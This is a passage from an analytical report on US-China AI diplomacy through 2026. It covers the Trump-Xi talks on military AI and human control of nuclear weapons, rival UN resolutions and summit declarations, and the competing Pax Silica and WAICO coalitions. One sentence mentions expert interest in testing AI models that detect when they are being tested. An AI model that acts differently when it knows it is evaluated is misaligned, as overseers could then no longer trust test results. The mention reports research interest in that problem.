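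Trump publicly rejected AI regulation the same week. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his remarks alongside the talks. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later Xi stood next to him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. By then, Bessent had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

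Trump's public and private positions conflict less than they appear to. He argues that regulating American companies would let China overtake them, and a telephone line with Beijing is consistent with that because it doesn't regulate any company. His administration also runs a scheme for reviewing advanced models before release, which the German Marshall Fund describes as only nominally voluntary. He may therefore accept checks at home and talks with Beijing but oppose any rule that other countries help write. A foreign government that wanted to follow the American position would find little to copy except this opposition to shared rules.

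### What was said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. An unsigned report on a financial news site, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), calls them "minimum" instead. "Joint" would mean that the same guardrails apply to both countries, and "minimum" that there will be few of them. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

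The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of it: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

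These versions would have different effects in practice. Suppose a general orders an offensive and sends out drones that choose their own targets. The third version would permit this because a human launched the operation, but the first would forbid it because the drones make military decisions with nobody involved. All three versions require only that a person be "involved", which is weaker than the "human control" in the Lima statement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved but may have little control.

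None of the three appeared in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's own account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The same account uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a plan to improve relations in general, so Chinese officials could have used them for human control of AI if they had regarded it as agreed.

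Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. Leaders often agree in private before officials settle the wording, and China may prefer to wait for a text. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Other governments have only Bessent's recollection of the Shenzhen agreement, in three versions. The agreement came in the same month as the UN conference on autonomous weapons, where governments needed precise wording and agreed only to keep talking.

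The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

### Who made the nuclear pledge, and when

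The Lima sentence is the best test of whether other states followed the United States and China, because both governments put it in writing and two years have passed. The order in which the nine nuclear-armed states acted is evidence against the idea that the two leading powers set an example for the rest.

Britain and France had already made the pledge. In June 2022 the British government promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. That summer the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise was stronger than the Lima sentence because "informing" covers warning systems, which the Lima sentence leaves out.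 The three governments described it as long-standing policy and, if so, none of them adopted it by following another state.

In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. China did so in Lima six months later, in the shorter form. Of the nuclear-armed states, China therefore looks most like a follower, although it followed a rival's request rather than a joint example. It may also have been describing its existing practice, since the Chinese leadership has always kept tight control of its nuclear weapons.

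In September 2024, two months before Biden and Xi's agreement, about sixty governments at a summit in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI that included a similar sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. The document covered much else, so the nuclear sentence may not have been the reason. The governments that did endorse it cannot have been following what Biden and Xi agreed in November.

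There is no clear case of any other nuclear-armed state (Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea) making the pledge after Lima because the United States and China had made it. Russia may be cautious because of Perimeter, a system Soviet engineers built to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how much the system leaves to people.

In December 2024 Congress gave the American side of the pledge some legal backing. It wrote into the annual defence act a policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This counts as a change in domestic law, the third of the four levels of following, but it happened in one of the two countries that made the agreement.

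### A norm that the powers would not accept from others

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of using AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It called on nuclear-armed states to declare in their published policies that such systems would remain under human control and would not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. About 115 states voted for it, more than forty abstained, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. None of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voted in favour.

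The United States and China had thus agreed on a norm with each other, then declined to support a text with much the same purpose when other countries presented it. One explanation is that they object to who proposed it. In a bilateral statement, they choose every word and answer only to each other. A resolution puts the subject before an assembly where most members have no nuclear weapons and many want to abolish them, and gives those members grounds to ask questions every year.

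But the resolution is broader than the Lima sentence, which concerns a single decision. It covers whole systems, including the communications and warning networks where armed forces may most want to use AI. A government could mean what it said in Lima and still find the resolution too broad. The American position may also have changed between administrations, since Biden's made the pledge and Trump's cast the vote. A vote on a resolution that repeated the Lima sentence word for word would show more clearly whether the powers dislike the content or the forum.

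The states that voted yes supported the norm against the wishes of the countries that are supposed to lead, so they were not following those countries' lead. They had little to lose, because a state without nuclear weapons gives up nothing by asking others to control theirs. As with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the states with nothing to give up went further than those that would have had to change something.

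### How other governments answered the talks of autumn 2026

Much of what other governments said about AI in September 2026 came before the summit's results were known, so it was not a response to them. On 23 September Pakistan warned the UN Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology, and its foreign minister called for human judgment and control over AI. China had already called for AI to remain under human control at all times in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. So although Roytburg observes that Xi's words at the White House on 24 September echoed those of speakers at the Council, Xi did not necessarily borrow the language from them.

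After the summit, China tried to connect the bilateral talks to wider ones. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and repeated that the UN should have a central role in governing AI. Trump had rejected that role for the UN days earlier. A government that wanted to support the two powers' joint position would have had to work out whether that position included the UN.

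As of early December, no third country seems to have adopted wording from either summit, asked to join the incident channel, or set up a matching one because of it. No published survey or survey experiment appears to have measured whether agreement between the United States and China raises support for AI rules in other countries.

This record supports the view that talks with so little substance cannot set a norm. Other governments quickly adopted the 2015 understanding on commercial espionage, though it was also hard to verify, because it gave them wording to copy and protection they wanted. The September 2026 texts contain no rule about conduct, and the Shenzhen agreement has no agreed text. Even before the Washington summit, the German Marshall Fund advised low expectations because recent US-China dealings had produced "little other than frustration". James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated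 with China, told a Brookings event in October that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

Others think a thin agreement can matter because it permits further talks. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argued in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Kyle Chan of Brookings said Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" before they can engage. He suggested that the two sides begin by discussing incidents that are already public and expand the discussions gradually. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment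 thought technical exchanges, for example on how to test a model that detects it is being tested, could improve safety without binding either side.

Sacks and Chan's reasoning about the two powers could also apply to third states. A government that depends on American chips may hesitate to discuss AI safety with Beijing in case Washington objects. Once Washington has its own dialogue with Beijing, that government can point to it and could then share test results or incident reports with both sides. Common habits might develop from this sharing without anyone announcing a norm.

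This is plausible, but so far it is a prediction. It would be supported if governments that had avoided one side began dealing with both after September 2026, especially if they were the ones most exposed to American pressure. Ten weeks is too short to expect much of this. The American restrictions on foreign data centres also suggest that any permission has limits, because a country may talk to China about AI safety and still get into trouble for renting restricted chips to Chinese companies.

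Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they issue a joint text there that includes human involvement in military decisions, the other G20 members will be able to accept or reject it, as they could with the espionage principle in 2015.

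## Rival declarations on civilian AI and how far they differ

If competition between the United States and China fragments norms, the texts each country writes for other governments to sign should contradict the other's. Both have promoted many such texts on civilian AI since 2023. The clearest pair dates from 2024, when each country led a resolution in the UN General Assembly.

### Two resolutions in 2024

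American diplomats worked on their draft resolution with more than 120 countries, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The 11 March draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), listed 55 sponsors, not including China. By the day of adoption there were 123, including China (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). China's own resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), passed by consensus on 1 July with more than 140 sponsors and American support. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 70 of them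 must have sponsored both resolutions.

The two resolutions have much in common. The first numbered paragraph of each is a promise to bridge the "digital divides between and within countries". Both leave out military AI and call for rich countries to help poorer ones with skills and technology. China co-sponsored the American text, which also calls for common practices that prevent the fragmentation of AI governance.

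The Chinese resolution differs from the American one mostly in what it leaves out. The American resolution encourages testing before release, ways for users and outsiders to report faults, and labels on AI-made content. It also calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution has none of these provisions. It repeats most of the American definition of trustworthy AI but drops the words "privacy preserving". It includes more on training courses, joint laboratories and finance for developing countries, and it calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".

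China aimed that last phrase at the United States. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary, but at the same press conference he attacked an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI and chips, saying it would divide the world over AI standards and rules. The United States supported China's resolution anyway and made the investment restrictions final in October.

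Rivals competing for supporters have good reason to write compatible texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 120 governments mainly want help in acquiring AI and 70 mainly want safeguards. A text that offers only safeguards attracts 70 sponsors, while one that offers both can attract all 190. Neither promise is binding, so each power can add the other's favourite subject without taking on an obligation, and still keep its own emphasis. Opposing the rival's text would annoy the governments that like it, whereas a power that joins the negotiations can soften the phrases it dislikes and share the credit.

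The United States and China could support each other's 2024 resolutions on civilian AI only because the promises in them demanded little. The United States could not have supported the Chinese resolution if it had required lifting American restrictions, and China could not have supported the American one if it had required letting outsiders examine Chinese surveillance systems. The resolutions therefore show that the two rivals could agree on what to say about civilian AI, but they are little evidence of what either would give up.

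### Who signed at the AI summits

A series of international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Each produced a voluntary declaration, and the United States changed its position twice.

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the declaration | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No |
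| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86, plus two international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley declaration warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. China signed it, but not the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The Paris declaration dealt more with access, sustainability and "market concentration" (quoted in The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025), meaning control of AI by a few companies. The United States, by then under President Trump, refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

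The growing number of signatories is not evidence of growing support, because Britain invited far fewer governments than France and India did. Comparing what the same governments did each time is more useful. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, all American allies, signed at Bletchley with the United States and in Paris without it. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member governments voted unanimously on 6 February to endorse the Paris text. The vote came before Vance spoke, so it was not a reply to him, but his speech did not lead the EU to withdraw.

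Britain is the one prominent ally that might have followed Washington in refusing to sign. Its government said the declaration offered too little practical detail on global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. It also complained that the text neglected national security, and a few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name is consistent with that complaint but also with a wish to please Trump, and the refusal alone doesn't show which motive mattered more.

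The United States returned to the list of endorsers in New Delhi, alongside China and Russia. One of the declaration's seven themes is "secure and trusted AI", according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The others include economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

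Third states mostly kept signing whether or not the United States did, but the texts changed. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a move from safety and governance towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. The American return may therefore mean that the declarations had moved closer to the US position. But the United States was not the only cause of the change, since many governments wanted to talk about the benefits of AI before Trump did. France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" in 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, and India had its own reasons to put access and growth first.

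### A vote on the UN's scientific panel

At the UN, governments had to take sides more openly. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. It did so by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On the same day the United States demanded a vote on a different resolution and cast the only vote against it, but it did not do the same to the AI text, though it could have.

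The American position hardened when the Assembly appointed the experts on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

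American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour of the UN panel on AI, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Cyprus welcomed the panel in a joint statement for the EU and for countries including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Britain had stayed out of the Paris declaration along with the United States but did not join the United States this time, so its refusal in Paris looks less like a general habit of following Washington on AI.

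The vote is some of the best evidence that other governments do not automatically follow a leading AI power, because the United States had clearly stated its objection just before they voted. But seventy-two members cast no vote, and some may have stayed away to avoid offending either side. There is also no sign in the record that the United States threatened those who disagreed, and the result might have been different if it had made access to American chips depend on the vote.

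Nine days later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it probably didn't object to the panel over broad principles for AI. It told the Assembly that the UN should keep to its core missions and not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The New Delhi summit, a voluntary meeting hosted by a government, gave the UN no such role.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

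The first session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States took part despite its vote, but sent a White House adviser who stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave their top ranking to capacity-building, meaning the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups, including companies, researchers and campaigners, ranked safety first.

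The scientific panel's first report, which it presented at the session, helps explain the governments' choice. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent or so. A minister whose country has almost no computing power may think that Washington and Beijing should deal with the dangers of the most advanced models, and that the danger at home is being left behind.

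This ranking is closer to the Chinese resolution of 2024 than to the American one. In the February debate China had also urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The other governments are not necessarily following China, because the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, had made the same demand in its own name, and China has an interest in supporting what so many potential partners already want. Tanner and colleagues give a single ranking for all governments, which cannot show whether American allies and Chinese partners answered differently.

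The ranking suggests that an agreement between the two powers on safety tests for advanced models would offer other governments their second choice. Those governments might well sign, but many would ask what help came with it.

It is too early to know whether the UN process will change anything. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants saw the Geneva talks as the first real opening for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found them abstract. The panel has a three-year term and made no policy recommendations. The Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

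The G20 reached agreement more easily. In September 2026 its innovation ministers issued a statement that both the United States and China accepted. This is weaker evidence of common norms than a UN vote would be, since G20 ministers usually leave out whatever a member refuses to accept. But the United States held the G20 presidency, and the statement came in the same month as Trump's speech at the UN against global control of AI. His government will apparently accept a joint text with China when the United States, rather than the UN, leads the negotiations.

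### 1,041 documents

Researchers at the University of Cambridge think talk of an AI race has hidden a good deal of agreement. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, published in July, Turobov (2026) drew on 1,041 policy documents to argue that international bodies with very different members were converging on what AI governance should achieve. The article refers to nine bodies but names only eight, the same eight covered by the two studies behind it.

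*Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) covers 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024. Just over half came from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the rest from NATO, the World Trade Organization and the UN. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) covers 327 documents from 2015 to 2024, published by the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the Pacific economic forum APEC and the G20.

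In both studies, a language model first sorted passages by theme, and people then reviewed the results. In the second study, they checked the model's quotations, developed the final themes by hand and drew a network linking each body to every theme its documents mentioned at least eight times. Checking quotations catches passages the model invented or misread, but is less likely to catch passages it missed.

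All four bodies in the second study shared ten themes, including digital transformation, gender equality, education and skills, work, and climate policy. The researchers found that the bodies pursue similar aims by different means, and call this functional equivalence. On transparency, for example, APEC wants officials to consider carefully where AI should assist decisions, and ASEAN wants people to be told when an AI system is involved. The African Union wants systems that fit local cultures, while the G20 relies on general principles. Turobov argues that all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions.

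Turobov expects this agreement to last because it comes from shared problems rather than negotiation, so a quarrel between two governments cannot undo it. The UN vote of February 2026 somewhat supports this view, since nearly every country that voted went ahead without the United States. But there are several reasons to doubt that the agreement is very deep.

The ten shared themes are broad. Almost any government document on AI will mention digital transformation or skills, and two governments can both discuss work even if one protects employees and the other helps employers replace them. "AI risks" is not one of the ten. It is among the fifteen most frequent themes in the African Union and G20 documents, but not in those of APEC or ASEAN. Governments' statements to the UN in 2026 likewise showed more agreement about using AI than about its dangers.

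Some of the agreement between these bodies comes from copying, since the G20 took its 2019 AI principles from the OECD. The bodies also share phrases. In October 2024 ASEAN and the United States issued a statement on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and the G20 used the same words under Brazil's presidency that year. Brazil's documents also included the phrase AI "for good and for all", which resembles the language of China's resolution. But G20 leaders had used that phrase under India's presidency in 2023, so China may have borrowed it from them.

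Many governments belong to several of these bodies and sign different texts in each. The second study finds a split over data. The African Union and ASEAN favour national control because they fear that foreign companies will take their data, train models on it and sell the results back to them. APEC and the G20 favour letting data cross borders. According to the study, this split does not follow the rivalry between the United States and China, which both belong to APEC and the G20. Seven ASEAN countries are also members of APEC, and Indonesia belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20, so its officials have helped to write both kinds of text. A forum's documents may therefore reflect what its members could agree on at the time more than what any one government believes.

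The same problem affects the G20 documents on their own. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, found that none of the 71 documents used the language of race or rivalry about AI. This is not very surprising, since the United States and China both had to approve the main declarations. Turobov acknowledges that the G20 said little about ownership, profits and market power, and those are subjects on which its members have most to lose.

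Documents alone cannot show whether two approaches to AI governance are functionally equivalent. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan. Under ASEAN's voluntary guide, the bank should disclose that it used AI. Under European data protection law, the customer can usually also demand that a person review the decision. Both rules promote transparency, but only the second gives the customer a way to change the outcome. To establish equivalence, researchers would need to compare what happens to people who complain, for example how many get a wrong decision reversed.

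Finally, both collections end before 2025, so they don't cover how these bodies responded when the United States turned against UN governance of AI, or when each power started to build its own grouping. The studies are good evidence that governments shared a vocabulary before the rivalry intensified, but their evidence on how competition has affected that vocabulary since is weak.

### Where the camps differ

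The Chinese and American texts differ on who should be in charge. China wants the UN to have the central role, while the United States accepts shared language only where it gives the UN no authority over AI. Most governments that voted in February 2026, including American allies, were on China's side of this question, so the camps are very uneven and don't match the membership of Pax Silica and WAICO.

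China and the United States also differ on access to technology. China calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, while the United States controls chips and investment, and the two policies cannot both be carried out in full. On this issue, what a third state has signed matters less than who supplies it, because a government that has endorsed open access may still have to obey American rules to get American chips.

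The American and Chinese positions differ less clearly on human rights and testing. Both topics were prominent in the American resolution of 2024 and received little attention in the Chinese one, but the Trump administration now puts growth first. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. On regulation, the sharpest disagreement in the texts of 2026 is between the United States and the EU, although they are nominally on the same side.

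The rival camps hardly differ on other norms. Every major text endorses trustworthy AI and help for developing countries, and child safety is becoming another shared concern. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, called for AI products designed to be safe for children. A few weeks later, the UN secretary-general proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva. Governments would probably support these aims whether or not Washington and Beijing got along.

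Countries that agree on an aim can still set up separate arrangements for carrying it out. The United States and China, for instance, both want developers to test models. The US government's testing centre has agreements with five American companies to evaluate their models. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy launched an international initiative to pool testing methods and benchmarks. If neither side accepts the other's results, a company in Kenya or Brazil may have to pass two sets of tests to satisfy a principle that everyone has signed.

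## How states choose between the American and Chinese AI coalitions

The United States and China have each founded an AI coalition that other governments can join. By August 2026 the two had 61 different signatories between them, counting the European Union as one, and only Kazakhstan had signed up to both. A third state's coalition choice is whether to join one, both or neither.

A government sides with one power by joining its arrangements and staying out of the other's. Siding with Washington improves its chances of getting the best chips and American investment in mines, factories and data centres, but leaves it exposed to changes in American export policy. Siding with Beijing offers training, finance and a role in shaping a new organisation's standards, but weaker access to the most advanced chips.

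A government hedges when it keeps ties with both powers to avoid depending on either. It can do this without joining either coalition, for example by buying American chips and running Chinese models on them. Hedging gives it a fallback if one supplier cuts it off, but it may have to maintain two kinds of system and reassure two suspicious partners.

Joining both groupings is the most visible way to hedge. The state gets the benefits of both and a seat in their meetings, but it risks expulsion from one of the groupings. A state that stays out of both offends nobody and can still buy from either side, but it has no vote on standards it may later have to meet and no claim on either grouping's funds.

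### Pax Silica and the June statement

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven countries: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. India signed in February (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). Tanner and colleagues count ten newcomers at a Washington summit in June, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, which brought the total to 24. Italy followed in July. Some totals are higher because they include Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, for example, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

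The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and non-binding. Its signatories want to cooperate along the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips to the most capable models. They intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", act against dumping and overcapacity, and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Washington often raises these concerns about China, though the declaration does not mention China by name. The signatories also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration contains no rules on how governments should test, label or limit AI systems, and it does not bar signatories from joining other groupings.

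The Carnegie Endowment says Pax Silica appears to be the front end of an effort to promote the American technology stack, the chips, data centres and models that American companies want to sell together. Bean reports other criticisms, including that the grouping is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

Pax Silica's own funding is modest. The United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance at the June summit, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). A Pax Fund, which reuses money from the American CHIPS Act, offers grants of $1 million to $50 million. Its first project is a system to verify and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. In December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported a proposed fund of $250 million and questioned how the United States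 would finance it. Kazakhstan's planned data centre complex alone would cost forty times the proposed amount, so members probably care more about private investment and export licences than about the fund.

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported that Bahrain signed without having joined, but wrongly gave Pax Silica 35 members.

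The June statement is closer to a norm than the declaration, because it concerns how governments ought to regulate. Its signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and plan to explore exporting their AI technology together. But a government could call almost any law pro-growth. The statement also welcomes "trusted" models, whether open or closed, without defining the term, so it does not clearly rule out a Chinese open-weight model.

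### What WAICO's members have agreed to

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures two weeks later. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, groups the signatories by region and counts Russia as Asian.

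| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10: South Africa, Algeria, Kenya, Ethiopia, Zambia, Senegal, Mozambique, Cameroon, Lesotho, Congo (Brazzaville) | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
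| Europe | 2: Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

WAICO has a more formal structure than Pax Silica. It is an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council can admit observers. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: helping developing countries acquire AI skills and technology, matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and supporting the UN's role. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional body for communications in former Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards.

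These accounts describe aims and institutions but mention no limits on the AI systems that members may build or buy. The work on standards could lead to such limits. If the Council adopted a Chinese method for testing models and members required it in their purchasing, companies would have to test their models that way to sell to them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce genuine pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards. The organisation was still settling its leadership over the summer.

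Drezner's category of rival standards requires two sets of rules, and so far neither the American nor the Chinese coalition has its own set. The two coalitions' members differ more in their suppliers and partners than in their obligations.

### The letter of August 2026

Kazakhstan alarmed officials in Washington by signing in Shanghai three weeks after joining Pax Silica. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes in detail a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on 14 August. The draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "a commitment", but it does not name China. The threat, according to a Reuters story carried in Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), was that Washington would exclude countries that also signed up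 with China.

The intended recipients were the 35 signatories of the June statement, including the United States. Pax Silica had only 25 signatories, so some governments would have received a warning about losing a membership they did not have.

Reports differ on whether the letter went out. Stanciuc writes of a group "now receiving" it, but also notes that Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change first. Two days later, Diarra (2026) called it unsent in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*. No later report seems to confirm that the State Department sent it.

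By October this mattered less, because the department had taken the same position in public. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) quotes the department's view that no country can be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision of AI. The word "substantively" leaves room for exceptions. A government could sign WAICO's agreement, send a junior official to the meetings, and claim that this was not substantive. American officials can decide each case as they like, which lets them make an exception for a country they need, but every other government has to guess what they will allow.

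China responded by appealing to openness. Its embassy in Washington said the two powers should use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and that "AI should not be owned by major countries". China has not made a matching threat, and it has less reason to. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies.

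In mid-November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, ten members of Pax Silica also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration creates five working groups to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

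*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories, and Kazakhstan is not among them. The ten are the American coalition's seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all of which had joined before the June summit. Kazakhstan's absence probably isn't a punishment for joining WAICO, since none of the countries that joined the American coalition in June signed, and neither did the EU. The United States may be building an inner group of its closest partners so that it can share more with them without expelling anyone.

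No government is known to have left either grouping because of the warning. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, still counted Kazakhstan in both on 22 October.

### When joining both pays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the American coalition is worth 10 to a state and the Chinese one 4. If the state joins both, the United States expels it with probability *q*, but the state keeps the Chinese benefits either way. Its expected gain from joining both is 4 + 10(1 − *q*), compared with 10 from the American coalition alone. The American threat of expulsion therefore deters the state from joining both only if *q* is above 0.4.

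| Chance of expulsion, *q* | Value of joining the American coalition only | Expected value of joining both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |

Rivalry raises *q*, because the more American officials fear that technology will leak to China, the less they will tolerate a partner that belongs to both coalitions. If cooperation between the two powers lowered *q* from 0.6 to 0.2, the same state would switch from joining only the American coalition to joining both. Cooperation could therefore make states less divided between the coalitions even if the two powers never agreed on a rule for others to follow.

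The talks of autumn 2026 do not seem to have had this effect. The press reported the State Department's remark about trusted partners a month after Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. A channel for reporting incidents gives American officials little reason to worry less about chips and minerals.

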